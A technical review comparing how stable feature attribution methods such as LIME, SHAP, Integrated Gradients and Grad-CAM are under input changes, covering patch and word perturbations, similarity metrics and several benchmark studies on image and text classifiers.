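Most definitions of stability would not produce comparable rankings. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) distinguishes the added-features test from definitions based on input robustness.

The closest match to the comparison by Jin and colleagues is an older one by Xue and colleagues, who fixed the stability of the explanation and measured its size, instead of fixing its size and measuring its stability.

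| | Jin and colleagues | Xue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | ViT, ResNet50, ResNet18 | ViT, ResNet50 |
| Features per image | 196 patches | 64 patches |
| Text | six TweetEval tasks | TweetEval sentiment only |
| Inputs | 2,000 images, 10,653 tweets | 250 per classifier |
| Methods | LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, MFABA, random | LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, gradient saliency |
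| Fixed | top 25% of features | consistency, and stability at radius 1 |
| Measured | stability rate | share of features needed |

A method that ranks the decisive features first should need few of them before its explanation passes. Xue and colleagues used smoothed classifiers, which average their predictions over copies of the input that keep each feature with probability $\lambda$. For such a classifier, the guaranteed radius follows from the probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ of the two leading classes:

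$$r = \frac{p_A - p_B}{2\lambda}$$

A radius of 1 therefore requires a lead of $2\lambda$. The leading class must be 25 percentage points ahead when $\lambda = 1/8$ and 50 points ahead when $\lambda = 1/4$. In effect, the test measures how many top-ranked features the classifier needs for the leading class to reach that lead.

Xue and colleagues also required the full input to keep its label when any one feature outside the explanation is removed. Whether this is guaranteed depends on how far the classifier's top class leads the runner-up on the full input, which is the same for every explanation. If the lead is too small, the input fails for all four methods, so it does not help compare them.

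SHAP tended to need the fewest features and gradient saliency the most. Xue and colleagues did not consider the result decisive, because many of the curves were close together. In a related test, they showed the classifiers only the top one, two or three eighths of the features and checked whether the answer was correct. Accuracy was generally highest with SHAP's selections and tended to be poor with gradient saliency's.

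This supports SHAP's good position on images, though the two studies are not fully independent because they share two authors, Xue and Wong. Xue and colleagues write that the curves were close "especially for Vision Transformer and ResNet50", which implies that the methods differed more clearly on the text model, RoBERTa, than on the image models. But Jin and colleagues found the reverse.

The choice of methods may explain part of this. Gradient saliency ignores the sign of a word's effect, so it might select "lovely" early in the runway tweet, which would reduce the classifier's lead for "negative" and mean that extra words were needed to restore it. Jin and colleagues did not include gradient saliency, so their text results would not show a weakness of this kind. The image classifiers also differed. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned all their models on partly masked inputs, which might have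 made the image models less sensitive to exactly which patches a method selected.

### Why might text separate the methods less?

Jin and colleagues report the difference between images and text but do not test what causes it. Four explanations seem plausible, and there is some indirect evidence on each.

Jin and colleagues report that tweets in the emotion task average 28 tokens, so an explanation keeps about seven. If one word, such as "furious", determines the prediction, every reasonable method will include it, and the other six will hardly matter. The evidence in a photograph is usually spread over dozens of patches, so the methods can differ more. One could test this by comparing the methods on longer texts, preferably film reviews or news articles with several hundred tokens. Jin and colleagues restricted their smoothing experiment to tweets of at least 40 tokens, but they used random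 selections there, so the results don't cover LIME or SHAP.

The padding of short texts is the only one of the four that comes from the measurement itself. For a tweet of 28 tokens, padding starts at radius 22. The text plot in the draft runs to a radius of 60, which only a tweet of about 80 tokens could reach without padding. The emotion task had just 50 items with 40 or more tokens. Beyond a radius of about 30, only those items could add anything new, and the rest of the curve is repetition, so the right-hand side of the plot provides almost no separate evidence. Padding doesn't erase a difference that was present at the last real radius. It also has almost no effect at radii of two or three, so it wouldn't explain the methods being equally close at small radii.

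The number of classes is another possible explanation. Hate speech, irony and offensive language are yes-or-no tasks, sentiment has three classes, and emotion has four. When there are only two labels, an explanation that tells the classifier nothing useful can still get the same label as the fuller tweet about half the time. This raises the stability rate of poor explanations and narrows the gap to good ones. ImageNet has many similar classes, such as cardoon and artichoke, so much smaller changes can alter the label. The emoji task is an exception among the text tasks because it has 20 classes, and it may make up a large part of the data. The validation sets of the six tasks add up to exactly 10,653 items, 5,000 of them from the emoji task. If Jin and colleagues used those items, the yes-or-no tasks make up less than a third of the data. Separate results for each task would show whether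 the methods differ more on emoji than on irony.

The last explanation is that RoBERTa learned to fill in masked words before fine-tuning, so it may cope well with missing tokens whichever ones a method removes. Jin and colleagues suggest this kind of training as a likely reason why transformers lose accuracy more gradually under smoothing. But RoBERTa's training hides about 15% of the tokens, while an explanation hides 75%, and RoBERTa does not seem especially tolerant of that much masking. When Jin and colleagues averaged predictions over copies that kept a random quarter of the features, its accuracy on the emotion task fell from 83.4% to 39.8%. ViT's fell from 89.3% to 66.3%, even though ViT had 1,000 classes to choose from.

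Low accuracy and high stability can occur together, though. If RoBERTa predicts the same emotion whenever most of a tweet is missing, its predictions will often be wrong, but they will rarely change when a few words are added back. Every method would then look about equally stable at small radii. One could check this by counting how often each explanation alone gets the same label as the full tweet, and how often that label is the most common one for masked tweets.

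Short texts, few classes and masked training don't always make the methods look alike. Xue and colleagues tested RoBERTa on short tweets with three sentiment classes, and the methods still seem to have differed more on text than on images. Padding played no part in their test because there was no curve over large radii for it to extend. This makes padding a somewhat more likely explanation for the similarity in the other test, but the two tests differ in too many other ways to confirm that padding was the cause.

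### Does scoring by patch put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage?

Another possible explanation is that the image test favours LIME and SHAP. Both methods score whole patches by switching them on and off, and the stability test does the same. Integrated Gradients scores individual pixel values, so its 768 scores for a 16 by 16 colour patch have to be combined into one.

The way pixel scores are combined into patch scores affects which patches rank highest. Suppose one patch contains two pixels with scores of +0.9 and −0.8, and another contains two with +0.2 each. Adding the scores ranks the second patch first, with 0.4 against 0.1. Adding their absolute values ranks the first patch first, with 1.7 against 0.4, although its scores nearly cancel out. Ranking by absolute values could therefore fill an explanation with patches like the first, which do little for the label.

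If the software simply adds the scores and uses a baseline of zero, however, nothing is lost. Let $G(\alpha)$ be the classifier's output when each patch $p$ is multiplied by a brightness $\alpha_p$ between 0 and 1. Applying Integrated Gradients directly to these brightnesses gives

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial \alpha_p}(t,\dots,t)\,dt = \int_0^1 \sum_{j \in p} x_j\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}(tx)\,dt = \sum_{j \in p} \mathrm{IG}_j(x)$$

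For Integrated Gradients, the sum of the pixel scores in a patch equals the score the method would have given the patch as a single feature, so pooling can't put it at a disadvantage.

A difference remains in which inputs the methods examine. Integrated Gradients moves from a black image to the full one by brightening every patch at the same rate, so halfway along, the classifier sees the whole turtle at half brightness. The Shapley value, with missing patches set to zero, can be written in a similar form:

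$$\phi_p = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\big[f(S_t \cup \{p\}) - f(S_t)\big]\,dt$$

Here $S_t$ is a random set that contains each of the other patches with probability $t$. At $t = 1/2$, the input contains about half of the patches at full brightness and none of the rest. The stability test uses inputs like these, but Integrated Gradients never evaluates the classifier on them. A classifier may respond quite differently to a dimmed image of a turtle than to one with missing patches.

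This mismatch could well explain some of the lead that LIME and SHAP have on images. It should also exist on text, where Integrated Gradients shrinks all the embeddings together while LIME and SHAP remove whole tokens. If it were the main cause, LIME and SHAP should have some lead on tweets too, unless random selections are already so stable that there is little room for one. A direct test would be to compute gradients on images with randomly missing patches. If the resulting explanations were as stable as SHAP's, the low rates of Integrated Gradients would be due to the inputs on which it computes gradients, not to its use of gradients.

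## Which methods are most stable when the image itself changes?

Grad-CAM often ranks near the top in tests that alter the image and compute a new attribution. LIME and SHAP tend to rank near the bottom, although they had the highest rates on images in the stability-rate comparison, which did not include Grad-CAM. LIME ranked low in three separate studies, so that result is probably real, though LIME's random sampling may explain some of it. The order of the other methods depends heavily on how one measures the distance between two attributions, and the study with the most realistic image changes reports numbers that can't all be correct.

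### Measuring the distance between two attributions

Suppose a method scores six patches of the turtle photograph, and scores them again after someone brightens the picture slightly:

| Patch | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| head | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| shell | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| front flipper | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| rear flipper | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| sand | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| water | 0.05 | 0.05 |

*Top-k overlap* is the fraction of the $k$ highest-ranked features that the two attributions have in common. With $k=3$, they share the head and the shell but not the third patch, so the overlap is 2/3. The *Jaccard* version divides by the number of features that appear in either set, which gives 2/4. With $k=4$, both versions equal 1 because the two flippers have only swapped places. A small change in scores at the cut-off can therefore cause a large drop in overlap.

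*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) defends top-k overlap because the absolute size of a saliency score means little, since software nearly always rescales the map before displaying it. The paper also proves that, for smoothed saliency maps, at least $i$ of the top $K$ features stay in the top $K$ after any small change to the image if the gap between the $i$-th and the $(2K-i)$-th highest scores is large enough. For example, guaranteeing that half of the top 100 pixels stay there requires a clear gap between the 50th and the 150th highest scores, which are likely to be close in a map with many thousands of values.

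*Spearman rank correlation* uses the whole ranking. If $d_i$ is the change in the rank of feature $i$, and there are $n$ features without ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Identical rankings give $\rho = 1$, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. In the example, two patches move by one rank each, so $\rho = 1 - 12/210 = 0.94$.

*Structural similarity* (SSIM) compares the average brightness, the contrast and the pattern of the two maps within small windows, then averages the results over the map. Identical maps score 1.

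Other measures use the size of the scores. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, apply three of them. Let $a(x)$ be the attribution for image $x$, and let $x'$ range over all images in which no pixel value differs from $x$ by more than a small amount. *Maximum sensitivity* is the largest change in the attribution, the *local Lipschitz estimate* is the largest change per unit of change in the image, and *relative input stability* uses proportional changes in both:

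$$\max_{x'} \|a(x)-a(x')\|, \qquad \max_{x'} \frac{\|a(x)-a(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}, \qquad \max_{x'} \frac{\|a(x)-a(x')\|\,/\,\|a(x)\|}{\|x-x'\|\,/\,\|x\|}$$

On all three measures, lower values mean more stability. In the example, the distance between the two columns of scores is 0.158. If the brightened image is at a distance of 2 from an original of length 40, the change per unit is 0.079 and the ratio of proportional changes is about 2.3. These values are for one altered image, whereas each measure is the highest value over many altered images.

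Maximum sensitivity and the Lipschitz estimate depend on the scale of the attribution scores, while relative input stability does not. Multiplying every score by ten would leave the explanation unchanged but make the method look ten times less stable on the first two metrics. The choice of metric can therefore change which method looks more stable, as it does for two variants of Integrated Gradients. IDGI weights features by their squared derivatives, and Blur IG starts from a blurred image instead of a black one. On a Vision Transformer, Myana and colleagues measured a maximum sensitivity of 0.009 for IDGI and 0.065 for Blur IG, so IDGI looks about seven times more stable. On relative input stability, where lower is also better, Blur IG scores 7.1 and IDGI 15.9. The ranking reverses in the same way on all six ImageNet models they tested.

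Their Lipschitz estimate also adds almost nothing to their maximum sensitivity. They drew 50 random alterations per image, changing each pixel value by up to 0.1 up or down. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, nearly every alteration has a length of about 22.4, so the Lipschitz estimate is roughly the maximum sensitivity divided by 22.4. The two sets of results for ResNet101 do differ by this factor. Fifty random draws also give only a lower bound on the true maximum, because a deliberate search might find a higher sensitivity.

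### Early results with small image changes

Much of this work goes back to Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), who showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* that nearly invisible changes to a photograph can greatly alter its saliency map. They searched for the change that altered the attribution most without changing the predicted label or shifting any pixel's value by more than a set amount.

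Ghorbani and colleagues found that when they randomly shifted every pixel up or down by 8 brightness levels, the original and altered images shared fewer than 30% of their 1,000 highest-scoring pixels. This happened with all three methods they tested: gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes scores backwards through the network. Integrated Gradients was the hardest to disturb when they searched deliberately for changes that would alter the map. They also report that random changes hardly affected the overall shape of the maps, so two maps can share few of their top pixels and still highlight the same part of the picture. The movement of a map's centre of mass matched the visible change better than either top-1,000 overlap or rank correlation did.

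Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) introduced the local Lipschitz estimate to the field in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. They compared LIME and SHAP with several gradient-based methods and with occlusion, which covers parts of the image one at a time. They concluded that perturbation-based methods are more prone to instability than gradient-based ones. Ranking the methods by stability rate gives the opposite order.

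The evidence on images comes mostly from 100 handwritten digits. LIME was the least stable method, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola blame its use of superpixels, since a small change in the input can alter the score of a whole region at once. They don't single out SHAP in the same way. The search was too slow to run on more than a few ordinary photographs. In one of these, the classifier's probability for "bull mastiff" went from 0.7308 to 0.7307 while the gradient saliency map changed completely, so gradient-based methods can be very unstable too.

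The search used 40 trials per image for LIME and SHAP, and 200 for the other methods. A shorter search usually finds a smaller maximum, so this would have made LIME and SHAP look more stable, if anything. LIME's random sampling is a more serious problem. If two runs of LIME on the same image give attributions that differ by 0.05, altering the image by a distance of 0.01 will produce a Lipschitz ratio of around 5 even if the alteration has no effect on the classifier. The smaller the alteration, the more the ratio reflects sampling noise. Running LIME twice on the unaltered digit would have measured this noise, but the experiments did not include such a control.

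There is also some theory that speaks against an inherent difference between the two types of method. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) compares SmoothGrad, which averages derivatives over noisy copies of the input, with a version of LIME that adds continuous noise instead of switching features off. Both have a Lipschitz constant of at most

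$$L = \frac{\nabla f_{\max}}{2\sigma}$$

where $\nabla f_{\max}$ is the classifier's steepest slope and $\sigma$ is the spread of the noise. The number of features doesn't appear in the formula. A shared upper limit does not mean that the two methods are equally stable in practice, and ordinary LIME uses on-off masks and a finite sample. Still, it suggests that the instability of LIME on the digits had more to do with sampling and superpixels than with the basic idea of altering the input.

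### Rotation, noise and compression

The Feature Attribution Stability Suite uses five image changes that users are more likely to meet than tiny pixel changes: a 15-degree rotation, a sideways shift of 20 pixels, a 50% increase in brightness, random noise, and JPEG compression at a quality setting of 40. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar applied them to about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten classes) and COCO (everyday scenes with several objects). They computed attributions for three convolutional networks and a Vision Transformer, using Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and GradientSHAP, a gradient-based approximation of SHAP.

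The scores cover only pairs in which the altered image kept its original label. All four methods were scored on the same pairs, so this filter doesn't favour any of them. However, because of the filter, scores for different alterations or collections come from different images, and these are the images on which the classifier was most robust.

The composite score is the average of SSIM, the rank correlation rescaled from 0 to 1, and the Jaccard overlap of the 100 highest values. The rescaling makes weak correlations look stronger than they are, since two unrelated rankings score 0.5. The table below converts the ImageNet correlations back to the usual scale of −1 to 1.

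| Method | SSIM | Rank correlation | Top-100 Jaccard | Composite, ImageNet | Composite, CIFAR-10 | Composite, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

Grad-CAM leads on every component. Its Jaccard overlap of 0.31 means that about 48 of the top 100 values are shared, compared with 11 for Integrated Gradients, 7 for GradientSHAP and 13 for LIME. LIME has a slightly higher top-100 overlap than Integrated Gradients on all three collections, and it ranks last only because of SSIM. When only the other two components are averaged, LIME falls just behind Integrated Gradients and ahead of GradientSHAP on every collection.

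### How reliable are these numbers?

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar report that only 0.1% of images kept their label after the 20-pixel shift. This is very hard to believe, because the shift is only 9% of the image's width, and an object that has moved so little is still easy for an ImageNet classifier to recognize. They suggest that the blank strip at the edge confuses the networks. But a 15-degree rotation leaves slightly more of the image blank, about 10%, and 31% of images kept their label after it. Comparing the labels of unrelated photographs would give a rate of roughly 0.1% if the labels were spread evenly over 1,000 classes. A software error, such as mismatched pairs, seems at least as likely as real sensitivity to the shift.

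The retention rates also contradict each other:

| By alteration | Kept label | By collection | Kept label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 30.9% | ImageNet | 63.3% |
| Shift | 0.1% | CIFAR-10 | 11.5% |
| Brightness | 0.8% | COCO | 28.9% |
| Noise | 34.5% | | |
| JPEG | 1.0% | | |
| *Average* | *13.5%* | *Average* | *34.6%* |

Both halves of the table summarise the same grid of models, datasets and alterations, so the two averages should be equal. Weighting the datasets differently can't explain the difference. The highest rates for any model on any dataset were 88.1% for rotation, 0.6% for the shift, 9.0% for brightness, 94.4% for noise and 11.7% for JPEG. Even a model with all five of these rates on ImageNet would average 40.8% there, well below the reported 63.3%.

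Other figures are also inconsistent. The smallest set of retained pairs reportedly had 553 members, but 0.6% of the 40,000 ImageNet images is 240. Grad-CAM's composite score on ImageNet is 0.72, which is below its lowest reported score for any of the four networks, 0.79. The reported total of 6.4 million attributions is exactly what 80,000 images would require if every pair had passed the filter.

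A separate problem is that the networks were not trained to predict CIFAR-10 or COCO labels. For CIFAR-10, they kept their 1,000 ImageNet classes and received images enlarged sevenfold, so a blurry dog could be labeled as any of about a hundred breeds. For COCO, an untrained final layer with 80 outputs replaced the original. If its weights were random, as they normally are in a new layer, the "prediction" on a COCO scene is an arbitrary mixture of the network's internal features. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar argue that the CIFAR-10 mismatch is harmless because both images in a pair pass through the same network. That is fair for comparing two maps, but the maps still explain labels that no user would want explained.

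ImageNet is therefore the only one of the three datasets that resembles normal use. Grad-CAM's lead on it is so large that it would probably remain if the errors in the counts were corrected. Smaller differences, such as the 0.03 between Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP, are much less certain.

### Coarse maps and pixel measures

Grad-CAM's lead in top-100 overlap comes partly from the measure itself. On a convolutional network, its map has 7 by 7 cells, which are enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide. The 100 highest values all sit close together around the peak of the hottest cell, and if the same cell stays hottest, most of them stay in the top 100. Integrated Gradients has 150,528 separate values, and its top 100 can come from anywhere in the image. Thousands of other values are nearly as high, so small changes can push values out of the top 100.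 Both methods could highlight the turtle's head before and after a little noise is added, and Grad-CAM would still get a far higher overlap.

LIME benefits for a related reason. With about 100 superpixels per image, an average superpixel covers 500 pixels, all with the same score. The top 100 values therefore come from the highest-scoring superpixel, and the software's tie-breaking method determines which ones are selected. The software may well pick the same 100 values both times if that superpixel still scores highest and keeps its outline, but the overlap drops to zero if another superpixel scores higher. LIME's average of 0.07 could combine a few near-perfect matches with many complete misses, unlike the scattered losses of Integrated Gradients.

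Rotation also favours coarse maps, because the suite compares the two maps position by position without rotating the second one back. A pixel 60 pixels from the centre moves by about 16 pixels when the image turns by 15 degrees, so even a method that follows the turtle's eye perfectly would lose most of the overlap between its top pixels. In Grad-CAM's map the same movement is only half a cell, so the peak may not move at all. This choice partly explains the finding that rotation disturbs attributions more than noise or compression. A fairer comparison would rotate the second map back and pool every method's maps into the same patches before counting the overlap.

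SSIM has a different bias, which probably works against LIME. The suite rescales each map so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, and then computes, in windows of 11 by 11 pixels,

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_1\mu_2 + c_1}{\mu_1^2+\mu_2^2+c_1} \times \frac{2\sigma_{12} + c_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+c_2}$$

where $\mu$ stands for the averages, $\sigma^2$ for the variances, $\sigma_{12}$ for the covariance, and $c_1 = 0.0001$ and $c_2 = 0.0009$ prevent division by zero. An Integrated Gradients map often has a few extreme pixels. After rescaling, they take up most of the range and squeeze everything else into a nearly uniform grey. Take two such maps with the same average and a standard deviation of 0.01 within a window, but with patterns that have nothing to do with each other. The covariance is 0, and the score is $0.0009/0.0011 = 0.82$. With a standard deviation of 0.2, which is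 more like a window on the border between two LIME superpixels, two unrelated patterns score 0.01.

The Integrated Gradients maps could therefore have an SSIM of 0.71 and still barely agree, and their rank correlation of 0.21 suggests that they agree little. LIME's last place in the suite depends entirely on SSIM, so it is weak evidence that LIME is less stable than Integrated Gradients.

### Requiring the output to stay close

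Keeping the predicted label fixed matters because small amounts of noise often change it. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added random noise of up to 0.05 to the pixels of an image, and about half of the noisy copies got a different label. At 0.06, the share rose to 85%, so a test that didn't filter out these copies would mostly have compared explanations of different predictions.

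But an unchanged label is a loose condition. The classifier can become far less confident without changing its answer, and a good attribution should probably change when that happens. Kiourti and colleagues therefore count an altered image $x'$ as similar to $x$ only if the classifier's raw score $F_y$ for the predicted class $y$ also stays close:

$$|F_y(x) - F_y(x')| \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad \|x - x'\| \le \rho$$

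*Output-similarity robustness* is the average distance between the attribution for $x$ and the attributions for such images, so lower values are better. A small generative network, trained separately for each original, produces the images. Training takes from 46 seconds to about three minutes per original.

The tests covered only gradient-based methods and a few relatives, not LIME, SHAP or Grad-CAM, and used handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method, while Integrated Gradients and a simpler method that multiplies each derivative by the pixel value did poorly. The result for Integrated Gradients is surprising because Ghorbani and colleagues had earlier found it the hardest to disturb. However, they rescaled all attributions to the same total, while the new measure uses plain distances. This difference may matter because both of the methods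 that did poorly multiply derivatives by the input, which changes the size of the scores.

Kiourti and colleagues argue for their measure, output-similarity robustness, mainly by comparing well-trained networks with badly trained ones. On CIFAR-10, for example, where the two networks had accuracies of 83.9% and 56.9%, an older sensitivity measure ranked Integrated Gradients last on the better network and fourth on the worse one. Output-similarity robustness ranked the methods in the same order on both, which they take as a sign that it measures the attribution method and not the network. That may be right, but the order would also be consistent if one method produced larger numbers than another, because its distances would then be larger on every network. Repeating the comparison with rescaled attributions would distinguish the two explanations.

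The condition on the output is also less strict in practice than in the definition. The examples use $\delta = 5$. A drop of 5 in the raw score, with the other scores unchanged, divides the odds of the class by 148 and could take its probability from 99.9% to 87%. The training formula, as printed, penalises drops smaller than $\delta$ and not larger ones, which is the opposite of what the definition requires. This may be only a misprint, since plots of the generated images show differences within the limit.

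### A ranking of seventeen methods

The broadest comparison is LATEC, a benchmark by Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. For images, it covers 17 attribution methods on photographs, retina scans and satellite pictures, with two convolutional networks and a Vision Transformer for each. It ranks the methods on six measures of input robustness, which avoids averaging scores on different scales. These are the ranks for six of the methods, where 1 is the most stable:

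| Method | Local Lipschitz | Maximum sensitivity | Continuity | Relative input stability | Average of all six measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 9 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Gradient saliency | 7 | 8 | 9 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 8 | 12 | 1 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1 | 13 | 11 | 8.3 |
| LIME | 16 | 16 | 4 | 17 | 14.5 |
| Kernel SHAP | 17 | 17 | 5 | 16 | 14.5 |

LIME and Kernel SHAP tie for last place on average. This agrees with Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's earlier conclusion and rests on much broader evidence, though the measures don't require the label to stay the same. Klein and colleagues advise against using either method on high-dimensional inputs such as images, partly because of this result.

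The position of Integrated Gradients is far less certain, since it comes first on two measures and eleventh or lower on the other four. The two measures missing from the table are variants of relative input stability that divide by the change in the classifier's output or in its internal representation. All three versions give almost the same ranks, so the average in effect counts one ranking three times. If relative input stability counts only once, Integrated Gradients moves up from fourth to second among these six methods, with an average of 6.5. It is still behind Expected Gradients, at 5.8, but ahead of gradient saliency and Grad-CAM, which tie at 6.8. LIME and Kernel SHAP remain far behind, at 13.3 and 13.8.

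LIME and Kernel SHAP do well on only one measure, continuity. The five methods that rank highest on it all score regions of the image rather than single pixels, which fits the idea that coarse maps have an advantage. But the four lowest-ranked methods also score regions, and two of them are close relatives of Grad-CAM, so coarseness can't fully explain the ranking.

GradientSHAP, also called Expected Gradients, is the method whose ranking differs most between the two benchmarks. It has the best average rank in LATEC but comes third of four in the Feature Attribution Stability Suite, behind Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. The baseline may explain some of this difference. Expected Gradients normally averages over many baselines drawn from real data, which should even out some of the fluctuations, but Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar gave it a single baseline of zero. With only one baseline,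 it becomes a noisier estimate of Integrated Gradients. Its scores in the suite are consistent with this, falling slightly below those of Integrated Gradients on every component.

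## Which methods are most stable when the words of a text change?

In the comparison covering the most methods on text, gradient saliency was usually the most stable when near-synonyms replaced some of the words. Integrated Gradients usually came second and LIME last. A study of only LIME and Integrated Gradients found a much smaller difference between them. LIME's low scores are probably due largely to its random masks. These tests try many altered texts and keep the one whose ranking differs most, so they also select the runs where the random masks happened to change LIME's ranking most. The choice of similarity measure matters even more. On one collection of symptom descriptions, LIME looked unstable in 98% of attempts by one measure and in 2% by another.

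### Replacing words instead of adjusting pixels

A word cannot be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel can, so most studies replace words with near-synonyms and search for the replacements that change the attribution most.

*Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) uses a typical search. It masks each word in turn to find which ones affect the attribution most, and starts with those. For each word, it collects 15 candidates with similar embeddings and discards any that are a different part of speech or change the predicted label. It computes a new attribution for each remaining candidate, keeps the one that changes the attribution most, and moves on to the next word, replacing at most 40% of the text. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) considers 50 candidates per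 word and also requires the embedding of the whole sentence to stay similar.

The substitutes are often poor synonyms. In the film reviews that Ivankay and colleagues used, the most common replacement for "movie" was "cinematographic". Their main example is a news item about an American air base in Romania, where three substitutions reduce the correlation between the attributions for the original and altered texts to −0.07, while the classifier's confidence only drops from 0.99 to 0.97. One of the three replaces "Rumsfeld" with "Clinton", which is not a synonym. *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (2022) gives an example in which "endure" replaces "last", although "last" meant "previous". It reports that the meaning changed in 5.6% of the texts with substituted synonyms and the label changed in 9.0%.

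### Comparing rankings when the words differ

If every substitution replaces one word with one word, a test can compare the scores position by position, and Spearman correlation works as it does for images. But a user of LIME normally sees a ranked list of words. If "waited" replaces "sat" in the runway tweet, "sat" disappears from the list and "waited" has no counterpart in the old list. Top-$k$ overlap can handle this, but it ignores the order within the top $k$.

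*Rank-biased overlap* (RBO) compares the top one, top two, top three and so on, and gives the first comparisons the most weight. For lists $A$ and $B$ of length $k$,

$$\mathrm{RBO}(A,B,p) = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{k} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_{:d} \cap B_{:d}|}{d}$$

where $A_{:d}$ is the set of the first $d$ words in $A$, and $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the weight declines. Suppose LIME's ranking changes as follows:

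| Depth | Word before | Word after | Share in common so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hours | hours | 1 |
| 2 | sat | runway | 1/2 |
| 3 | runway | waited | 2/3 |
| 4 | but | but | 3/4 |

With $p = 0.5$, the sum is $0.5 \times (1 + 0.25 + 0.167 + 0.094) = 0.755$. Identical lists of four words would score only $1 - 0.5^4 = 0.9375$, because the formula stops at the end of the list. Dividing the sum by this maximum gives 0.81. With $p = 0.9$, the same calculation gives 0.74, because disagreements further down the list count for more.

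### How far can substitutions move LIME's ranking?

Burger, Chen and Le (*Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, 2023) first measured how much LIME's ranking varies when the text stays the same. They ran LIME with 1,000 to 7,000 masks and compared each ranking with the one from the default 5,000. The average similarity was 84% for descriptions of medical symptoms, 82% for tweets and 71.5% for film reviews, which are by far the longest of the three at about 230 words. These figures reflect both random variation and the effect of using fewer masks. For the main experiment, they fixed the number of masks for each collection and used LIME's variation on unaltered text as a baseline.

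The search does not change the highest-ranked words or stop words such as "the". For the other words, it keeps the substitutes that lower RBO the most. The predicted label has to stay the same, and an automatic measure checks that the text keeps a similar meaning. The limit on changed words is given as 10% in the paper's main text and 20% in its appendix, with at least three allowed in short texts.

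In one example, a patient describes a rash that gets worse in winter, the need to moisturize regularly, and joint pain. Replacing "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently" moves "joint" from third to eleventh place in LIME's ranking. The classifier predicts "peptic ulcers" both times, which may be wrong because a rash and joint pain are unusual symptoms of ulcers. After the replacements, a doctor who checked only the top few words would no longer see that joint pain contributed to the prediction.

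The averages are less extreme. The table below averages the results for BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. It covers the top five words of the reviews, the top three of the symptom descriptions and the top two of the tweets.

| | Film reviews | Symptoms | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank change, text unaltered | 5.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Rank change, random synonyms | 6.7 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
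| Rank change, searched synonyms | 11.5 | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| Top words kept, text unaltered | 83% | 83% | 90% |
| Top words kept, random synonyms | 81% | 81% | 75% |
| Top words kept, searched synonyms | 73% | 71% | 73% |

On reviews and symptom descriptions, substituting random synonyms changed LIME's ranking only slightly more than rerunning LIME on the same text did. Ordinary rewording of a long text is therefore unlikely to change the ranking much beyond LIME's normal variation between runs, and larger changes require a deliberate search for substitutions that cause them. Rankings for tweets are more sensitive, but tweets average only 11 words, so three substitutions replace more than a quarter of an average tweet.

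The search may overstate how much changing words affects LIME's rankings. It runs LIME on every candidate text and keeps the one whose ranking differs most from the original. Some candidates will be chosen because LIME happened to draw unusual masks rather than because the substituted word mattered. The baseline doesn't account for this selection. A fairer baseline would run LIME on the unaltered text as many times as the search does and keep the most different ranking. Rerunning LIME on the final text would also help.

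### Gradients, LIME and attention compared

Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, compared more methods. They used 200 texts from each of three collections and two classifiers, BERT and a BiLSTM (an older type of network that reads a text word by word in both directions). Their search accepts a substitution only if the classifier's score for the label stays within a set distance of its original score. The table shows the Spearman correlation between the original ranking and the most different ranking the search found.

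| Method | BERT, SST-2 film reviews | BERT, Yelp reviews | BERT, news | BiLSTM, SST-2 film reviews | BiLSTM, Yelp reviews | BiLSTM, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Occlusion | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Gradient times input | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
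| LIME | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Random scores | −0.34 | −0.25 | −0.39 | −0.32 | −0.24 | −0.38 |

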